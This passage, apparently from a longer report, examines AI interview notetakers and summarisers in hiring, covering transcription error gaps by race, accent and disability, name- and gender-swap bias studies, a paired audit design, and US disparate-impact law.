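*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested automated ways to find omissions, using notes from which the researchers had deleted a known fact. Asking a model whether anything was missing hardly worked. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with a deleted fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with a deleted fact and 6.2% of complete notes.

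Suppose an employer has 100 interview summaries, half of which lack an important fact. The first version would flag about 12 of the incomplete summaries and one of the complete ones. The second would flag about 18 incomplete summaries and three complete ones. Both would miss most of the incomplete summaries. The flag rates also changed when the researchers switched from their test notes to notes by commercial scribes, so an employer would have to adjust the method on its own interviews before using it.

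The interviewer could do something similar without software. As soon as the candidate leaves, she could spend a few minutes writing down the five or six points that matter most, and only then open the AI summary and check it against her list. Reading the summary first would shape what she remembers.

### How people behave when software takes the notes

All of these checks treat the conversation as fixed, but people may talk differently when they know software is listening. Comparing a summary with its transcript can't detect this, because the change is already in the transcript.

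The clearest evidence concerns conversations that people choose not to record with the software. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care, discusses the Ada Lovelace Institute's findings on why social workers avoid recording some people. If social workers mainly avoid recording the most sensitive cases, the people with the most at stake will have ordinary notes while everyone else has AI summaries. Any study that compares the two kinds of record will then also compare different kinds of people. Employers would face the same problem if candidates with a health condition or a difficult departure from their last job were more likely to refuse the notetaker.

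There is less evidence about what people say while the software is running. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* followed the introduction of a scribe at an American medical group and found no change in patients' satisfaction scores. Providers who used the scribe heavily got slightly higher scores for listening, but the difference could be due to chance. The social workers reported a clearer improvement in attention, though patients may not notice small changes, and satisfaction scores don't measure what anybody disclosed.

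Job applicants have already adapted to software that reads résumés. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that candidates use AI to match their résumés closely to the job description. Some recruiters have become suspicious of the results, and one called a perfect match a "yellow flag". Candidates who expect an AI summary might start to speak in short, quotable claims and drop their caveats. Dana's answer about the booking software would become "I cut missed appointments by a fifth", and the manager would not learn about the text reminders even from a faithful and complete summary.

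Interviewers may adapt too. A recruiter who wants a point in the notes might repeat it aloud: "So you cut missed appointments by a fifth." If Dana just nods, the transcript will contain the claim without her caveat, and the software may attribute it to her.

An employer could test for such changes by recording every interview and randomly splitting the candidates into two equal groups. It would tell one group that AI will summarise their answers for the hiring manager, and tell the other, truthfully, that a person will write the notes. Comparing how often the candidates in each group's transcripts hedge, admit mistakes and mention colleagues would show whether the announcement alone changes what they are willing to say.

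## Whether transcripts and summaries treat groups of speakers differently

An average error rate can hide much worse transcripts for some speakers. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognition systems. The most accurate one made three times as many errors for Black Americans as for white Americans, although everyone read from the same set of sentences. Summaries show a less regular pattern. One model played down women's needs in care records, while another showed no difference between the sexes. In the largest test on résumés, ratings changed with the candidate's name, but no group consistently came out worse. Researchers have tested transcripts and summaries separately, so it is still unclear how much a candidate's accent or name affects a hiring decision made from an AI summary.

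### Error rates by race, accent and disability

Researchers usually compare groups of speakers by their word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The best-known figures on race come from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found average error rates of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems (cited in Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*). Systems have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 test, the most accurate one, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The gap in percentage points is much smaller than in 2020, but the ratio is larger. In an interview where the candidate speaks 4,000 words, those rates imply about 340 errors for a Black candidate and 110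 for a white one. The true numbers would probably be higher, because the volunteers in the test were reading aloud and people speak less clearly in conversation.

Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups in all nine systems. With OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, the rates for Black speakers (10.2%) and white speakers (9.4%) were too close to tell apart, mainly because Whisper did much worse than Qwen on white speakers. An employer that chose Whisper over Qwen for its smaller gap would get worse transcripts for both groups.

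Disability can make a bigger difference than race. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) used speech from people with dysarthria, which is unclear speech caused by a condition such as cerebral palsy.

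| Speakers | Systems | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | Average of six commercial services | 7% |
| Fluent aphasia | Average of six commercial services | 13% |
| Non-fluent aphasia | Average of six commercial services | 21% |
| Mild dysarthria | Best of eight commercial services | About 1–2% |
| Severe dysarthria | All eight commercial services | Over 51% |

The dysarthria test had only eight speakers, and the aphasia transcripts date from October 2023, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The differences within each condition are more useful. Software can transcribe mildly dysarthric speech about as accurately as other speech, but a transcript with an error for every second word is too inaccurate to summarize. An employer should offer a candidate with severe dysarthria a human note-taker.

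*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these gaps shrink for accents as systems improve, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap in error rates ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets.

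Those gaps overstate the problem for most speakers, because they show the worst accent in each set and include systems that few notetakers would use today. But in one set, even the system that did best on Vietnamese English had an error rate 10 points higher than it had on standard American English. Newer systems were sometimes much worse. For speakers with accents influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language, the error rate on one set rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and the next system released, Meta's MMS. Developers may not notice such an increase, since only 12 of the 61 benchmark tests in their technical reports covered a range of accents. If a vendor changed its speech recognition, an employer would have to test the new system on the accents of its own applicants.

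Background noise can also widen the gap in transcription errors between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise, Qwen's error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Taking a video interview in a noisy shared flat is therefore a greater risk for a candidate with an Indian accent than for one with a Canadian accent.

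### Misheard grammar, wrong names and invented sentences

The number of errors matters less to a hiring manager than which words they affect, as when Dana's "can't" becomes "can". In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested how five speech recognition systems handle two regular features of African American English, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Simplifying the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes", affected mostly that word. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

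The simplified consonants may do more harm in an interview than their small effect on the error rate suggests, because they can include past-tense endings. If a system transcribes "I worked with the suppliers" as "I work with the suppliers", a past duty becomes a current one. Mojarad and Tang also describe an earlier finding that a system may transcribe "be comin'", which refers to something a person does regularly, as "became".

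Transcription systems also often get names wrong. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026) reports that 15 systems got spoken street names wrong 39% of the time on average, with an 18% accuracy gap between people whose main language was English and everyone else. The company tested 78 speakers and was presenting its own method for reducing these errors. Interviews contain many similarly unusual words, such as the names of former employers, software and qualifications. A wrong name adds only one or two errors to the transcript's error count, but it could make a manager think that Dana has never used the booking system the job requires.

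Some systems also add sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem in Whisper. In one example, a speaker mentioned a viral illness, and the transcript added a treatment with "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Mei and colleagues later confirmed 56 invented passages in Whisper's transcripts and none in those from the other five services. Of the 56 passages, 53 were in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. This affected about 1.2% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 0.2% of the others. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand. Recordings with more silence were more likely to produce an invented passage, so people who pause to find words are at greater risk.

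Accents can cause the same fault. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 added 495 words, or 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with about 1% for American accents. Most of the additions were repeated phrases or minor filler, but about 9% changed the meaning. For example, "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Five newer systems that use a large language model to write the transcript each added less than 3.1% on the same recordings, so a buyer can avoid much of this problem. But many people may still be using products based on Whisper. Mei and colleagues cite 2024 press reports that one medical scribe built on it had transcribed over 7 million visits.

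A recruiter who reads a transcript in which a phrase repeats ten times knows that something went wrong. A summary may omit that passage or turn it into a plausible sentence, leaving the hiring manager with no warning. The same could happen with hundreds of smaller errors. A good language model might correct many of them from context, which would narrow the gap between speakers. Or it might leave out whatever it can't make sense of, so that candidates whose transcripts have more errors would get less complete summaries. Direct measurements of how many transcription errors remain in summaries, by group, are hard to find.

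### What happens when only the gender changes

A swap test can show whether a summariser is biased. The researcher copies a transcript, changes only the name or gender (Dana to Daniel, for example), has the model summarise both versions, and compares the results. Comparing summaries of men's and women's interviews can't show bias, because the men and women said different things.

If Daniel "led" the software project in his summary and Dana "helped with" it in hers, the difference might come from the name or from chance, since a model can word two summaries of the same text differently. Researchers therefore need many pairs of summaries. Ideally, they also summarize the unchanged text several times to measure how much the wording varies when the name stays the same.

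*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the study behind LSE's warning about women's health needs. It used 617 real descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London council. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to create a version of each with the gender reversed, after excluding texts that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared their tone, the number of words about topics such as physical health, and the frequency of individual words.

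Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures. Google's Gemma showed the most, and two older models, BART and T5, showed some.

| Word or topic in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The overall gaps are small. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, the men's had about one extra physical health word in every five or six. Individual pairs could differ much more. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the source. Gemma therefore mostly left out women's conditions rather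 than inventing men's, so a check for unsupported statements would have found little wrong.

Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. A positive tone might help in a job application, but councils allocate care according to need, so it could lead them to give a woman less support. An auditor who measured only tone might conclude that the model was biased against men. Tone was also a poor measure in this study because the two programs that scored it hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.09).

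Rickman did not ask social workers to allocate care from the summaries, so the study can't show how many decisions would have changed. It tested small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma from 2024, and current models may behave differently. The results are still useful to a buyer because they differed so much between two models of similar size and age. Rickman also cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias than other models when summarising Wikipedia articles. So finding no bias in a model's summaries of care records doesn't show that it will treat job interviews fairly.

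### Swapping names on résumés

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested how six models summarize résumés. They added first names typical of Black or white women or men to anonymous résumés and gave everyone the surname Williams. They then measured how easy each summary was to read, how long it took to read, and how positive, subjective and respectful of the person it was. A separate study with human resources staff indicated that these measures reflected differences the staff would care about.

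The summaries differed by race in up to 20% of the tests, compared with 3% for gender. Each test compared average scores across many résumés, so these percentages don't measure the share of Black candidates who got a worse summary. With enough résumés, even a tiny average difference becomes statistically significant. The percentages also don't show which group benefited. Command-R showed no racial differences, while Mixtral 8x7B showed them in an average of 17% of tests.

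The researchers also created clubs, awards and volunteering to match each candidate's supposed background. This makes the résumés more realistic, but where those details changed along with the name, the summaries could differ because the activities did. Rickman's test controls for this better, since each pair of records described exactly the same needs.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) changed only the applicant's name and worked on a much larger scale. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from official descriptions of job tasks and gave each one eight names, typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian women and men. Four models produced 982,656 summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth that evaluated how well that experience suited a real job advert. The models had to write "they" instead of "he" or "she",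 and 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name.

The factual sentences hardly changed when the name on the résumé changed. The evaluative sentence was equally positive on average for every group, but its wording changed considerably for a minority of résumés. In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, the one under an Asian woman's name praised "the ability to direct staff", while the one under a Black man's name listed "staff management". Only the second describes this as something the applicant has done. GPT-4o-mini made few such changes beyond its normal variation, and the three open models made more.

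To find out whether the wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models rate applicants' fit with the job from 1 to 10. They set a pass mark of 6 and counted how often two names would lead to different outcomes. If Dana passed under six of the eight names and failed under the other two, 6 × 2 = 12 of the 28 pairs of names would give different outcomes, or 43%. The table gives the averages for Gemma's summaries, which varied most.

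| What the rating model read | Pairs of names with different outcomes: GPT-4o-mini rating | Pairs of names with different outcomes: Gemma rating |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The evaluative sentence was clearly the least stable basis for a decision. With the full summary, the name mattered about as much as it did with the résumé, slightly less for one rating model and slightly more for the other. The case against résumé summaries is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, though the evaluative sentence still had some influence when the facts were there too. Among the tenth of applicants whose evaluative sentences varied most, 15.2% got full-summary ratings at least two points apart under different names, compared with 7.2% when the models read the résumés. An employer could ask for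 a summary without the evaluative sentence, which would remove the least stable part and cost nothing.

### Consistent disadvantage and instability

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the models rated the résumés directly. This pattern almost disappeared when the models read only the summaries' evaluative sentences, but individual ratings varied more.

Suppose a summariser lowers every woman's rating by 0.3 points and leaves men's ratings alone. Dana's rating falls from 4.1 to 3.8, and she loses the job to a man rated 3.9. Over hundreds of appointments, the employer hires fewer women. Comparing the average ratings of women and men would reveal the problem. Suppose another summariser instead raises the ratings of half the candidates in each group by 0.3 points and lowers the rest by 0.3. Dana can still fall to 3.8 and lose the job, but another woman gets one only because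 the summariser raised her rating. The group averages stay the same, so an audit that compares groups, as the American four-fifths rule does, would miss the problem.

The name may not be the main cause of this instability. Nghiem and colleagues had each model summarise the same résumé twice under the same name. In 72–88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the evaluative sentence, repeating the summary with the same name changed it as much. If the two changes were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. Some résumés are hard for a model to evaluate consistently, and almost any change can alter the result. Seshadri and colleagues found similar fragility in software that ranks résumés. Changing the name pushed a résumé out of the top five 46% of the time, but a few typing errors or another name from the same group sometimes had almost as much effect.

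An employer can find many of the unstable cases by summarising each interview twice and checking whether the two summaries lead to different ratings, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race or gender. A person would then read the transcripts of the interviews whose ratings differ. The employer could also average the ratings from several summaries. Averaging four halves the random part of the error if the summaries' errors are independent. It doesn't reduce a consistent disadvantage, because all four summaries would lower Dana's rating by the same 0.3 points.

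Speech recognition can combine the two problems because it makes more errors for some groups, and those errors may raise or lower ratings. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and a strong candidate deserves 4.5. If errors in the record shift ratings at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the candidate passes 84% of the time. If the candidate's accent doubles the standard deviation to 1 point, the chance falls to 69%. For a weaker candidate who deserves 3.5, the same change raises the chance of passing from 16% to 31%. The group's overall pass rate might therefore look normal while its best candidates lose jobs. A garbled answer probably also makes a candidate sound less competent, which would consistently lower the group's ratings.

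### From written records to spoken interviews

Résumés and care records are written text, and a name is a weak signal of who somebody is. An interview transcript records speech, so it can also contain dialect grammar, turns of phrase, hesitations, and remarks about a spouse or a place of worship. A summariser that passes a name-swap test could still treat speakers differently because of these cues. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) presents a benchmark for the related problem of whether models that evaluate job candidates react to linguistic shibboleths, habits of speech that can reveal someone's background.

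A text summary can also protect a candidate, because it hides an accent or a stammer from the manager. Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia which kind of transcript they preferred. All six who answered chose the version without fillers, broken-off words or repetitions, because it came closest to what they had meant to say. Whether this protection outweighs the extra transcription errors probably depends on how accurately the software transcribes the candidate's speech.

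No published swap test yet seems to follow a spoken job interview through to its summary. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) uses a method that would work for one, but its results don't carry over, because it tested AI assistants' answers to questions rather than interview summaries. It put the same questions, spoken in six different accents, to AI systems that process audio directly. Another model then compared the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and condescension, with no indication of which accent had produced which answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

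For hiring, actors could record Dana's answers in several accents. A commercial notetaker would summarise each recording, and the same model would also summarise a corrected transcript. Experienced recruiters would then rate the summaries without hearing the voices. If the ratings differed by accent only when the summaries came from the automatic transcripts, the employer would need better speech recognition rather than a different summariser. In *Perspective*, Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call for similar checks on medical scribes, using speech from realistic patients and doctors and measures beyond the word error rate.

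Dialect would be harder to test than accent because it can change the words being summarized. "She is happy" might become "She happy," whereas an actor can change accent and keep the words. Someone would have to rewrite Dana's answers in the dialect, and fluent speakers would have to confirm that both versions mean the same thing. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the summaries differed because of bias or because the answers differed in meaning.

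## How to test a hiring process that contains a summary for disparate impact

American employers usually test for hiring discrimination by comparing the share of each group that passes. AI summaries could change the result for one candidate in ten without affecting that comparison. A better test is to have people rate the same interviews from both the full transcript and the summary. With about 140 interviews per group, this could detect a moderate slant. Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind these tests, but rejected applicants and state agencies can still rely on it.

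### What applicants and employers must prove

*Disparate impact* is a markedly lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule or tool that is neutral on its face. An applicant doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established the doctrine, a power company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts that Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 1991, as part of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

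The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

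Suppose the dental chain's hiring manager draws up shortlists from AI summaries, and women make the shortlist less often than men. A rejected woman would have to show that the summaries caused the gap, though the interview questions or the manager could also have caused it. The best evidence would be how the same candidates fare when judged from the transcripts instead, but the employer holds the transcripts. Title VII does let her challenge the whole process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

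Most research on the validity of structured interviews tested ratings by people who saw or heard the interview. An employer might cite this research in its defence, but the research doesn't show that ratings from a summary predict performance equally well.

The applicant could propose, as an alternative, that managers read the transcripts. The employer would reply that each transcript takes 25 minutes to read, and the Office of Legal Counsel considers cost when assessing whether an alternative is equally effective. She would do better to propose something cheap, such as a notetaker with more accurate speech recognition, or summaries without a sentence evaluating the candidate.

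### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact, which they call adverse impact. Under this four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group (EEOC, 1978).

Suppose 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which fails the rule. But the numbers are small. If both groups had the same underlying chance of passing, the standard error of the difference would be:

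√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.067

The ten-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about 14% of the time. If two more women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the employer would have met the rule.

Large employers can have the opposite problem. If 40% of 10,000 men and 38% of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold, but z is about 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a small gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a large one may not count if the numbers are too small. When they are too small, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere.

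The rule covers sex and five broad racial and ethnic groups, so it poorly matches the known weaknesses of speech recognition. It doesn't cover disability, which accounts for some of the largest differences in transcription errors. It can also miss harm to people with a particular accent. Suppose a fifth of Asian applicants have an accent that the software transcribes badly, and errors in their summaries cut their pass rate from 40% to 20%. The rate for all Asian applicants would fall only to 36%, which is 90% of the rate for a group that still passes at 40%.

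Federal agencies also look mainly at the "bottom line", meaning the result of the whole hiring process. If managers reading summaries shortlist 40% of men and 30% of women, but 10% of each group are hired after the final interview, the agencies would usually take no action over the shortlist. Applicants can still challenge it, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't defeat a claim by people excluded at an earlier stage.

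### Whether a summary without a score counts

Vendors can argue that a notetaker only writes down what the candidate said, and that a person reads the text and makes the choice. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, an official set of questions and answers, contains a comparison that helps their case. The federal guidelines cover a college placement office if it picks which students to refer to an employer, but not if it refers everyone who is interested. A notetaker that passes on every candidate's file looks more like an office that refers everyone.

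In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge let a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes screening software, proceed in 2024 because its tools allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. A plain summary doesn't recommend or reject anyone, so vendors of summary tools could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them.

The argument for treating a summary as a selection procedure starts with how the employer uses it. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) cover any selection procedure "used as a basis for any employment decision". They include casual interviews and unscored application forms, so the lack of a score doesn't exempt a summary. If the manager has read nothing else about the interview, her judgement of it seems to have no other basis. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) makes a similar point about résumé screening.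 Even when recruiters formally make the decision, the software can influence how candidates are characterised before anyone reviews them. A summary tool is more like a placement office that refers every student but rewrites their résumés first.

The vendors' argument is reasonable when the manager attended the interview and uses the summary to jog her memory, but weak when she has only the summary. Whether the argument holds may matter less for a Title VII claim than it seems, because the interview itself is a selection procedure and the summary is part of how the employer uses it.

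The question matters more under state and city AI laws, whose definitions differ. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of an "automated employment decision tool" within the year before an employer uses it. A tool meets that definition only if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor or overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The city's rules exclude software that only transcribes an interview. A summary does more than transcribe, but a neutral page of prose doesn't look like a simplified output, and it would give the auditor no scores or recommendations from which to calculate rates. The same product could come under the law if its template ends with "Recommended for the next round".

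California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader. They cover a computational process that makes an employment decision or facilitates a human one, which fits a summary written for a hiring manager. They don't require an audit, but evidence of bias testing, or the lack of such testing, is relevant if an applicant sues.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law's definition of AI includes systems that generate content, so a vendor would struggle to argue that the law doesn't cover AI summaries.

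Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI that makes an important decision about someone or is a substantial factor in making it, including AI that produces content used as a basis for the decision. It exempted AI meant for a "narrow procedural task", an exemption that a notetaker vendor would probably cite. The legislature later postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to narrow it, so employers there should check which text is in force.

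| Law | What brings a tool within it | A summary with no score or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Uniform Guidelines | The employer uses it as a basis for a decision | Probably covered if the manager relies on it |
| New York City | A score, classification or recommendation that dominates the decision | Probably not covered |
| California | It makes or facilitates a decision | Probably covered |
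| Illinois | The employer uses AI, including AI that generates content, in hiring | Very likely covered |
| Colorado, 2024 text | It is a substantial factor in a decision | Probably covered, unless it counts as a narrow procedural task |

Of these laws, only New York's is built around a mandatory audit of pass rates or scores, and it is the least likely to cover a plain summary.

### What pass rates can miss

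Suppose two groups would each pass at 40% if managers read the full transcripts. The summaries then randomly reverse 10% of the passes and 10% of the fails. Out of every 100 candidates in each group, four lose a pass and six gain one, so the pass rate is:

40 − 4 + 6 = 42%

Both groups pass at 42%, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1, even though ten in every 100 candidates have received a different result. The table compares this case with two others.

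| Pass rate from transcripts, groups A and B | Share of results reversed, A and B | Pass rate from summaries, A and B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 42%, 42% | 1.00 |
| 40%, 40% | 5%, 15% | 41%, 43% | 0.95 |
| 40%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 42%, 34% | 0.81 |

In the second row, the software makes three times as many errors for group B, perhaps because it transcribes that group's speech badly. Group B still has the higher pass rate, because when fewer than half of candidates pass, random errors wrongly pass more people than they wrongly fail. But six out of every 100 people in group B lose a pass they would have earned from the transcript, compared with two in group A.

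The third row starts with the gap that failed the four-fifths rule. Random errors shrink it enough to pass, so an employer could improve its audit result by buying a less accurate notetaker.

The résumé summaries that Nghiem and colleagues tested are a real example of the first pattern, because changing the name could change the outcome even though no group consistently lost. The researchers argue that this is still unfair, but they recognise that it wouldn't trigger a disparate-impact test.

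A candidate who loses a job to a random error may have no discrimination claim. American employers can generally reject people for bad or arbitrary reasons, provided the reason isn't a protected characteristic. But an employer still has good reason to look for these errors, because they lead it to reject people its managers would have chosen.

### A paired audit of the source and the summary

An employer can measure what the summaries change by having people rate the same interviews in both forms:

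1. Take past interviews for one job, with at least 140 candidates from each group the audit will compare. Use the sex and ethnicity that candidates reported themselves, and get their permission.
2. Correct each transcript against the audio to produce the source. Have the notetaker write its summary from its own automatic transcript, on the employer's normal settings.
3. Remove names. Have two people rate each interview from the source and two others rate it from the summary, using the employer's usual scale. Nobody should see the same candidate in both forms or know what the audit is testing.
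4. For each candidate, subtract the average source rating from the average summary rating. Compare the average shift in each group.
5. Apply the pass mark. List every candidate whom both source readers would pass and both summary readers would fail, and every candidate for whom the opposite is true. Report both numbers for each group.
6. Compare the summary with the source for each person on the list, and record what went wrong.

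Suppose men average 3.6 out of 5 whether raters score the source or the summary, while women average 3.6 from the source and 3.4 from the summary. The summaries have lowered women's average by 0.2 points. If women had instead averaged 3.4 from both, the summaries wouldn't be the cause of the gap, and the employer would need to look at the questions and the raters.

The audit should collect ratings as well as passes and fails. Roy and colleagues had four language models assess 210 résumés and found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail judgements. This is probably true of human readers too, since a candidate whose rating falls from 4.7 to 4.1 still passes if the pass mark is 4. The models' choices between two candidates also depended on which one came first, so the audit should shuffle the order of the files.

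The sample size depends on how much the shifts vary. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, readers of the same record correlate at 0.64, and a source reader and a summary reader correlate at 0.54. With two readers for each form, the shifts would then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two groups, the employer needs:

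2 × (2.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 141 interviews per group

An ordinary comparison of pass rates would need about three times as many candidates. Suppose 40% of each group would pass if judged from the source. Lowering one group's scores by 0.2 points would cut its pass rate to about 31%, and detecting that gap would take about 440 candidates per group. Even then, the employer wouldn't know whether the summaries caused the gap.

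The paired audit is slow, though. Two people each reading 280 transcripts at 25 minutes per transcript would need about 230 hours between them, plus the time to correct the transcripts. Many employers don't interview 140 people from each group for the same job. A vendor could pool interviews from several customers, but only if they used similar questions and the same template.

Individual reversals are harder to measure than the average shift. If ratings follow a bell curve and 40% of candidates pass, then with these correlations two readers of the same transcript would reach different pass/fail decisions on 27% of candidates. Counting a reversal only when both transcript readers agree and both summary readers reach the opposite decision cuts chance reversals to about 5% of candidates. The summaries in this example would raise the reversal rate to about 8%.

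With 280 candidates, that means about 23 reversals, of which 14 would have occurred anyway. An audit of this size can't reliably tell those two numbers apart, but someone can read all 23 files closely. If several contain the same fault, such as a missing caveat or a misheard qualification, the employer knows what to fix. The employer should then repeat the audit on different interviews.

### Federal enforcement after the 2025 order

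In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. The Labor Department later dropped the doctrine from its rules on federal grants, as HR Dive reports. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

The biggest step was the opinion the Office of Legal Counsel gave the EEOC on 9 June 2026. It accepts that the Guidelines are still in effect but calls them unconstitutional. Its central argument is that nearly every hiring process disadvantages some group, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start basing decisions on race. The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated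 by doing so.

The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any notetaker would meet that standard because it saves managers time. A court may find it hard to reconcile "convenient" with the statute's phrase "business necessity".

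Courts don't have to follow the opinion. It is neither a judicial finding nor a change in legislation, and it binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule and January 2027 as its planned effective date. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

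Withdrawing the Guidelines wouldn't change Title VII. As National Law Review explains, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers would lose an officially approved way to prove that their procedures are job-related. Courts might keep using the Guidelines' principles. Some states and cities are adding audit requirements and enforcing their own disparate-impact standards.

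Private suits were always likely to matter more than federal ones for a tool like this, because the EEOC filed only about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, according to the employment law firm Littler (2026). But a private suit is difficult for someone in Dana's position. She would have to learn that the manager had relied on an AI summary, file a charge with the EEOC before suing, and obtain other candidates' results to show a pattern.

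The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer that replaces its notetaker only because an audit found that too few Black candidates passed could therefore face a claim from white candidates. It would be safer if the audit showed that the old summaries misreported what candidates had said, because that is a reason to replace the software no matter which candidates it harmed. To prove this later, the employer would need to keep the transcripts and summaries.

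## What the law says about keeping and correcting the record

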